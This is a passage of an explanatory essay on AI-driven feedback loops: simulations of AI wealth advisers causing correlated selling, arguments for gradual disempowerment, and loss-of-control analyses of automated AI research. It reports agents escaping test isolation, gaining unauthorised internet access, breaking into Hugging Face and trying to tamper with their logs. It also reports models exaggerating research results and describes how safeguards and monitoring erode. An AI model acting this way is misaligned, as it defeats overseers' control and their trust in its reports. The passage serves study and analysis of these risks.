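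Aldrich and colleagues also questioned whether the five-second pause ended the crash. From about when the crash began, reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 were increasingly delayed. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have left because they distrusted the prices they saw, and returned once the labels showed that the reports were late. The researchers called this analysis preliminary, and the pause may have been necessary for the labels to help. Because the pause and the labels came so close together, the crash is weaker evidence for circuit breakers than the sequence suggests.

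INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, by the finance researcher Bart Zhou Yueshen, describes another possible early contributor to the crash. Traders normally keep prices close across exchanges by buying where they are low and selling where they are high. In a study with Albert Menkveld, Yueshen found that this trading broke down just before the crash, which cut sellers off from buyers on other exchanges. He concludes that the true cause is still unknown.

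### A simulation of AI wealth advisers

The program behind the 2010 sale followed a fixed rule and used no machine learning. Kohli asks what might happen if AI agents managed millions of people's savings and most of those agents used the same few models.

The simulation covers 20 large US companies, with price movements drawn from 8,312 days of real data. The agents' trades also move prices. Each agent forms a view of each share, chooses a portfolio, runs a risk check and trades. It revises its view only when the client talks to it, which happens more often after large market moves, but the risk check runs every day. Half of the agents have a volatility target, and 30% halve their client's shareholdings after a loss of more than 15%. The agents are simple programs, not language models, but Kohli set the similarity of their views to match measurements of real models.

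Kohli first derives the loop gain κ for a simplified market in which twice as much selling lowers prices twice as far:

κ = π · ε · λ · α / D

Here α is the share of the market that AI agents manage, and π is the fraction of that wealth that follows a rule of selling after losses. The rule sells an amount ε for each unit by which prices fall. The ratio λ/D measures how far prices drop when investors sell a given share of the market. An outside shock ends up multiplied by 1/(1−κ), and the selling runs away if α reaches the critical share

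α* = D / (π · ε · λ)

We can find ε for a client who has $100,000 and never wants to have less than $80,000. The agent keeps three times the $20,000 cushion, or $60,000, in shares. A 1% fall in prices reduces the shares and the cushion by $600 each. The agent should now hold 3 × $19,400, or $58,200, but it holds $59,400, so it sells $1,200. The sale is 1.2% of the client's original wealth for a 1% fall in prices, so ε is 1.2.

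If half of AI-managed wealth follows this rule, and selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 5%, the loop gain is 0.5 × 1.2 × 5 × α, or 3α.

| Share of the market that AI agents manage | Loop gain | What a 1% fall becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.5% |
| 30% | 0.9 | 10% |
| 33.3% | 1 | no limit |

These invented numbers probably overstate the loop's danger. In Kohli's main simulations, price falls grow with the square root of sales, as research on real trading suggests, so selling four times as much only doubles the fall. The gain therefore drops as selling increases, and no AI share from 1% to 15% produced a runaway.

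Even when Kohli assumed the simplified market and gave every agent a risk rule, the estimated gain reached only 0.06 at an AI share of 20%, which makes a fall about 6% larger. Most of the simulated damage therefore seems to come from agents selling at the same time in response to the same news, not in response to one another's sales. But the estimate counts only reactions to the previous day's prices, so it could miss slower feedback.

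### Shared views and shared rules

Kohli measures market-wide damage by how far the agents' own trading lowers the index over five days, and reports the drop that only the worst 1% of periods exceed. This drop was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These drops were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with conventional automated advisers that had the same views but checked each client once a month on staggered dates.

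The difference hardly showed in ordinary statistics such as yearly volatility, which was 19.5% without AI agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. A regulator who watched only volatility would miss the problem. Kohli proposes adding up AI agents' trades across companies, with noise added to protect clients' privacy. In simulated markets, an index built from those totals and public prices predicted later tail losses fairly well (an R² of 0.56, where 1 is perfect), while the concentration of model providers had no predictive value.

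That second result is surprising, because AI providers are highly concentrated and their models agree with one another. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use. If N agents' views have an average correlation of ρ, they vary together as much as the views of this many independent investors:

N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

With Kohli's estimate of ρ, about 0.49, ten agents count as 1.8 independent investors and a million count as 2.0. Splitting the agents evenly among many providers would raise the figure only to 3.5, because the outputs of different companies' models are also correlated.

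However, market-wide selling didn't increase with concentration. An agent's view is mostly about which shares are better than others, so it sells one share to buy another. When many agents have the same view, they crowd into some shares and out of others, but they take little money out of the market. A risk rule makes an agent sell all its shares at once, and similar rules make many agents do so on the same day. When Kohli made agents act more strongly on their views, the largest moves in single shares grew from 3.90% to 4.85%, while the market-wide tail loss stayed about the same.

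Kohli concludes that a greater variety of models would reduce crowding in individual shares, but the simulated effect was small. Spreading clients more evenly across providers reduced the crowding measure by 1% (± 3) in the standard simulation and by 5% (± 3) when agents acted more strongly on their views. Tailoring advice more closely to each client reduced it by 10% and 15% respectively.

Variety did help when a single provider went wrong. Kohli fed one provider's agents falsely pessimistic news for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% when it served 10%. When the same news reached every provider, the number of providers made almost no difference.

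In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove, under stated assumptions, that the risk from a model shared by many agents can't fall below a certain minimum, however many agents there are. They work at the US Federal Reserve, but the views are their own. They recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring can't undo irreversible harm. Their numbers are illustrative, and estimating them from real markets remains an open problem. Kohli also finds a minimum for the variation in agents' views, but recommends changing the risk rules first if the concern is market-wide selling.

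Similarity between models may also be hard to measure in advance. Qiu and Han distinguish AI traders' forecasts from their internal representations of market data. Two traders with similar representations can make different forecasts on ordinary days if they weight the same features differently. Qiu and Han argue that these differences may shrink under stress, so a regulator who compared forecasts in a calm year could underestimate how closely the traders would act together in a crash.

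### Spreading out the sales

Kohli tested several remedies by rerunning the same simulated markets with and without each one, at an AI share of 5%.

| Change | Effect on the tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (± 5) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (± 4) |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24% (± 6) |
| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | −52% (± 6) |
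| A breaker that limits AI agents' trading on days of heavy orders | −35% (± 4) |
| The last three together | −63% (± 4) |

When the agents' combined orders passed 20% of a normal day's volume, the breaker capped them at 10%. It limited trading on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two measures, because fewer agents tried to sell together. A stricter breaker used alone (−59%) achieved almost as much as the combination but limited trading on more than half of all days.

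Spreading trades over time is consistent with the earlier finding that late corrections destabilise a loop, because the risk check still uses current prices and each day's sale is smaller. Spreading the trades resembles lowering k, the fraction of an error that each step corrects, and gives new buyers time to arrive.

The best way to reduce the tail loss depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut the tail loss by 65% and spreading the trades over time cut it by 19%. Unless the settings differ, a volatile market triggers all the targets at once, however slowly the agents trade. When every agent instead sold after a large loss, spreading the trades cut the tail loss by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients already reached that loss at different times because they held different proportions of shares.

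The three measures together had no measurable cost to clients on average. Under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, they reduced the tail loss by 59 to 70%. Their effect on clients' returns varied too much between those runs to show a clear gain or loss.

Kohli also replayed past market falls with AI agents added. With agents managing 10% of the market, the 2020 crash, a fall of about 40% without them, deepened by 8.6 percentage points. The three measures cut the extra fall to 2.5 points, with a margin of error of 2.6. In the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, the agents didn't make the lowest point lower. They sold early and had started to buy again before the market reached bottom.

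All these results depend on how the simulation represents other investors, who appear only as a formula for how prices respond to the agents' trades. Real investors might buy what the agents were selling and limit the fall in prices, or sell ahead of the agents and deepen it.

### Whether language models follow the crowd

In an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), language models followed the crowd less than people do. In such experiments, participants trade one after another, and each sees a private clue about an asset's value and what earlier traders did. If enough traders ignore their clues and copy the others, a cascade forms, in which later trades carry no new information and an early mistake can persist.

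If Hansen and Lee's result carries over to real markets, replacing some human traders with language models could damp one source of bubbles and crashes.

But the experiment doesn't cover the kind of selling that Kohli studies. Traders can sell together without copying one another if they respond in the same way to the same information. Suppose 100 traders ignore one another and each follow an independent clue that is right 70% of the time. About 30 will be wrong, and the others will outweigh them. If the traders still ignore one another but all use the same model to read the same news report, and its reading is right 70% of the time, there is a 30% chance that all 100 are wrong.

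*Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of simulated asset markets made up of language models, concludes that the models can produce many different market patterns and that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form. Models that tried to maximise their earnings could use sophisticated strategies, but might also make prices more volatile.

One profitable strategy is to exploit people who follow trends. In older economics work, De Long and colleagues showed that rational speculators can enlarge price swings this way. Suppose every $1 rise leads trend followers to buy enough to add another $0.60. An initial $1 rise then grows to $2.50, because each increase prompts more buying. Speculators who expect those purchases buy first and hope to sell to the trend followers later. If their buying raises the gain from 0.6 to 0.8, the same initial rise grows to $5.

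*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives this result for AI agents that learn by trading against a program that sets prices by formula. It also calculates the point at which market makers, the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell, stop doing so. They return only once the market is calmer than it was when they left, which is a form of hysteresis. In the earlier example of the strategy-switching agent, hysteresis prevented harmful switching, but here it prolongs a shortage of buyers. These results are theoretical.

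### AI agents in real markets

Official bodies have treated these loops as a possible threat for several years. Kohli cites reports from the Bank of England in April 2025 and from the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board in 2024, which all identify herding or concentration as ways AI could destabilise markets. Gong (2026) notes in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that international bodies also expect benefits, including better monitoring and analysis. Gong thinks AI agents will mostly work under human supervision and within set limits in the near term. A person who approves every trade could break the loop, unless thousands of others approve the same advice on the same morning.

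Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% used AI for investment decisions and 22% used it to help with their portfolios. Some AI agents can also place orders themselves. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examines language-model agents that brokers and developers offer for trading options, which are contracts that can cost their seller far more than the seller received for them. It rates each agent by the largest loss its orders could cause. As at Knight Capital, a limit applied to orders before they reach the market would protect the agent's owner even if the agent's own count were wrong.

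The flash crash is evidence that automated trading can take part in a rapid market fall, but it doesn't show how modern AI agents would behave. The case that these agents could cause market-wide selling rests on models and simulations. Kohli wrote at the end of October 2026 that data on trading by AI advisers don't yet exist at scale. Without such data, investigators would struggle to separate the agents' effect on a market fall from the effects of older automatic rules or the news that triggered the fall.

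## From unstable loops to catastrophe: the argument and its premises

Most of the feedback loops described so far did limited damage. Some researchers argue that larger ones could harm humanity permanently. Their arguments differ in detail but largely rest on four premises:

1. People are joining AI systems into faster and more tightly coupled loops.
2. Some of these loops amplify errors or pursue the wrong objectives.
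3. People will correct the loops too slowly, or will depend on them too much to stop them.
4. The damage can become irreversible before a limit stops it.

All four have to be true of the same loop. Automated trading is fast and tightly coupled, for example, but exchanges can cancel trades.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes fictional catastrophes involving many companies, governments and AI systems, none of them mainly to blame. In one, companies automate their management because those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they cause harm. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies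 then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people largely because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces human workers, soldiers and officials, that need shrinks. People could then lose their influence permanently, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

### Faster and tighter loops

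The sociologist Charles Perrow popularised the idea of tight coupling in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a tightly coupled system, one part affects the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that a fault can spread before anyone intervenes. Perrow argued that some serious accidents are inevitable if such a system is also complex. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a safety-engineering method to AI, also points out that a loss can occur while every component works properly. Critch adds that tight coupling tends to spread, because engineers often fix its problems by coupling the parts more tightly.

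The clearest evidence that loops are tightening comes from AI companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

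Coupling can also appear where engineers tried to prevent it. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

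Evidence for the rest of the economy is weaker. One reader of Critch's post objected that its stories assume the economy always adopts the most efficient option, whereas large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers may resist automation. Perrow's conclusion is also disputable, because some organisations run complex, hazardous systems with few accidents. Critch recommends that AI developers learn from these organisations.

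### Forces that damp the loops

Kulveit and colleagues argue that changes in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and win rules that raise its profits further.

But many loops also contain opposing forces. In markets, lower prices attract buyers, and in some chains of language models, later models corrected many of the earlier ones' errors. A reply to *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* points out that factories have run neural networks in closed loops since the mid-1990s. Their engineers limit how far and how fast the software may change each setting.

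In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise, protest and vote for restrictions, so Jedlička finds it implausible that society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition.

This criticism is slightly too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider such checks and explain why they might fail. One institution's influence over another can help people or harm them. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their money to shape government policy and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI companies and pays an income to people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes.

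Neither side has measured which forces would be stronger. Opposition would not necessarily stabilize the system, because a strong reaction that comes late can overshoot, as any correction can. Jedlička also expects that the anticipation of very advanced AI alone could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

### Corrections that come too late

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, analyses a typical AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. It defines loss of control as the inability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

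Time matters in this definition because a correct decision can come too late to help. The company's safety team might rightly decide to shut an agent down, but only after a slow approval process or after the warning had waited in a queue. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast agents act. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time. Companies also describe checking an agent's work after a session ends, when engineers may already have added the agent's code to the company's software.

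The study also describes how safeguards could weaken together. Managers want faster work and staff tire of false alarms, so the company grants exceptions, removes alerts that rarely find anything and gives reviewers more code to check. Suppose human review and automated monitoring each miss 10% of dangerous changes, independently. Together they miss 1%. If each starts to miss 30%, together they miss 9%. If they also start to miss the same changes, together they miss 30%.

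A slower loop runs through the company's software. The agent writes code and tests, and reviewers and automated checks then judge its later work partly against them. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests meant to catch it may come to have the same bias.

Carlucci and colleagues built their analysis from public documents and haven't confirmed that any of this happens in practice. The analysis therefore shows how timely control could fail at a company with many safeguards, but not how often it does. Their account of weakening safeguards also assumes that the agent isn't trying to evade them.

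A common reply is that institutions add safeguards after accidents. US regulators introduced new trading pauses after the flash crash. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement-learning work while it strengthened security and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Both are examples of negative feedback, but they came after the damage. Such learning works best for failures that first happen on a scale people can survive.

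Dependence could also make a brake too harmful to use. In one of Critch's stories, governments could shut down the automated companies only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who need their goods. Kulveit and colleagues add that a country that limits AI may fall behind those that don't, which gives it a reason to lift the limits. Dependence of that kind is still a forecast, since OpenAI could pause some of its own training without depriving anyone of food.

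### Whether a limit comes in time

Every runaway loop eventually reaches a limit, but people may not survive long enough to benefit. In Critch's story of the automated companies, the limit is the supply of resources that humans need and machines don't.

In another story, two countries build AI systems to detect attacks and retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. The first response is already catastrophic, so the error doesn't have to grow over many rounds. Putting people in charge of the launch doesn't help if they have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. A slower war would give someone more time to make peace.

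Past incidents were contained, which is evidence that today's loops usually reach a limit before they cause a catastrophe. Knight Capital's losses ended within an hour, share prices recovered from the flash crash the same afternoon, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic model within days. But in each case someone could stop the system from outside or restore an earlier state, so these incidents are weaker evidence about loops that nobody can stop or damage that nobody can undo.

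The number of cases matters too. Even if none of 100 serious incidents had become a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe per incident could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate 100 incidents would pass without one about 5% of the time. Future incidents may also involve more capable systems than past ones.

### Control theory without a model of society

Calculating whether a loop is stable requires some knowledge of its environment, and nobody has a reliable model of a whole society. Basir, who treats society as the plant in a control loop, accepts that models of AI's social effects need not be fully predictive and uses them to identify plausible feedback paths. Identifying these paths can help a government decide what to monitor, but it doesn't show whether a loop's gain is 0.9 or 1.1.

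The small-gain theorem requires less information, only an upper limit on each part's gain. But nobody has established such limits for voters, companies or governments either, and people may change their behavior when they learn what a model predicts.

This objection rules out proving either that society is heading for catastrophe or that it is stable. Carlucci and colleagues decline to estimate the likelihood or severity of the hazards they describe, because the necessary data aren't public. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's estimate of a 50% chance that people will gradually hand over control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. That estimate is a personal judgement, not the result of a stability calculation.

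### AI research that improves AI

AI research is the hardest case to dismiss because AI systems already do much of the work, software improvements can take effect almost immediately, and each round can produce a more capable system.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, begin with a standard economic model of innovation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research effort. In its usual form, the model is

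dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

where λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency then roughly doubles the number of AI researchers that those chips can run, so L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

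(dA/dt) / A = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

r = λ/β > 1

The ratio r is the returns to research effort, which economists can estimate by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, and growth is twice as fast after efficiency has doubled ten times. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8, and growth is half as fast after ten doublings. The threshold of r = 1 therefore differs from a loop gain of 1, because AI keeps improving below it, but at a falling percentage rate.

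Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The estimates are very uncertain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also judged such acceleration plausible but found the evidence inconclusive.

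People still do part of the research, so the present loop is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two factors: how much research effort grows as AI becomes more capable, and how much AI's capability grows as software becomes more efficient. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They roughly calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain has been about 9% per point, so the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs, though the gain has been rising recently.

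### What happened when models tried to invent a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models can invent something new as well as write code faster. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. They had to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

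GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which let them pick out lucky results, and both exaggerated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training but still didn't match its results.

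These results count against the idea that AI could already run the whole research loop. But they cover only one problem, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. The test also doesn't measure r, which describes how research effort translates into progress, whether people or AI do the research.

A company that trusted the exaggerated write-ups might build useless methods into its next model. If it has people check every result, their time limits how fast the loop can run. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked for up to six days on questions from two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected both results. The agents had found many of the faults when they reviewed their own work, but they mostly added caveats instead of changing direction. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the work, which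 may have influenced them.

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven measures of algorithmic efficiency in August 2026 and found no clear acceleration, though it did find acceleration in mathematics and in the discovery of software flaws.

Even if growth accelerates, it may stop soon. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Chan and colleagues list other possible limits, including training runs that can take three months or more and shortages of computing power for experiments.

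If the acceleration lasted, it would also make correction harder. As explained earlier, no correction can stabilise an error that grows by itself if the measurements are more than 1.44 doubling times old. With r above 1, the doubling times keep shrinking, so any fixed delay, such as the time needed to pass a law, would eventually be too long. This assumes that dangerous errors grow along with capabilities. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up safety research too, but warn that people who do less of the research may lose the expertise to spot problems in it.

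### Collapse and drift

A catastrophe could come through instability, when an error grows, or when a single reaction is so violent that the system can't recover, as in the automated war. It could also come through slow drift to a stable but bad state, which doesn't require errors to grow out of control.

Critch's automated companies are closer to drift. In Critch's account, competitive pressure is a control loop that keeps the economy moving towards faster production. If one company slows down to protect people, it loses business until it speeds up again or closes. This is negative feedback that works well but has the wrong target. A company whose AI truly served people could survive in such an economy only if serving them didn't slow it down too much.

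Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which the correction weakens over time. Suppose that each year, decisions that ignore people's interests move public policy one point away from what people want. If voters, workers and consumers undo half of the existing gap each year, the gap settles at two points. If AI reduces their influence until they undo only a tenth, it settles at ten, and if they undo only a hundredth, at a hundred. The loop gain stays below 1 throughout. Rapid economic growth could meanwhile make the change harder to notice.

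Drift can also make a society more vulnerable to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues quote Atoosa Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that small harms from AI could gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible breakdown. Suppose a society can survive a deviation of up to 10. It can absorb a shock of 5 if it starts at zero, but not if drift has already moved it to 8.

Trading pauses, spending caps and slower agents can prevent some collapses. They do little against drift, and might even help keep a bad state stable. To detect drift, people need a measure of their own influence that doesn't depend on how well the economy seems to be doing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complex laws have become. They leave open how much influence people could lose before they couldn't win it back.
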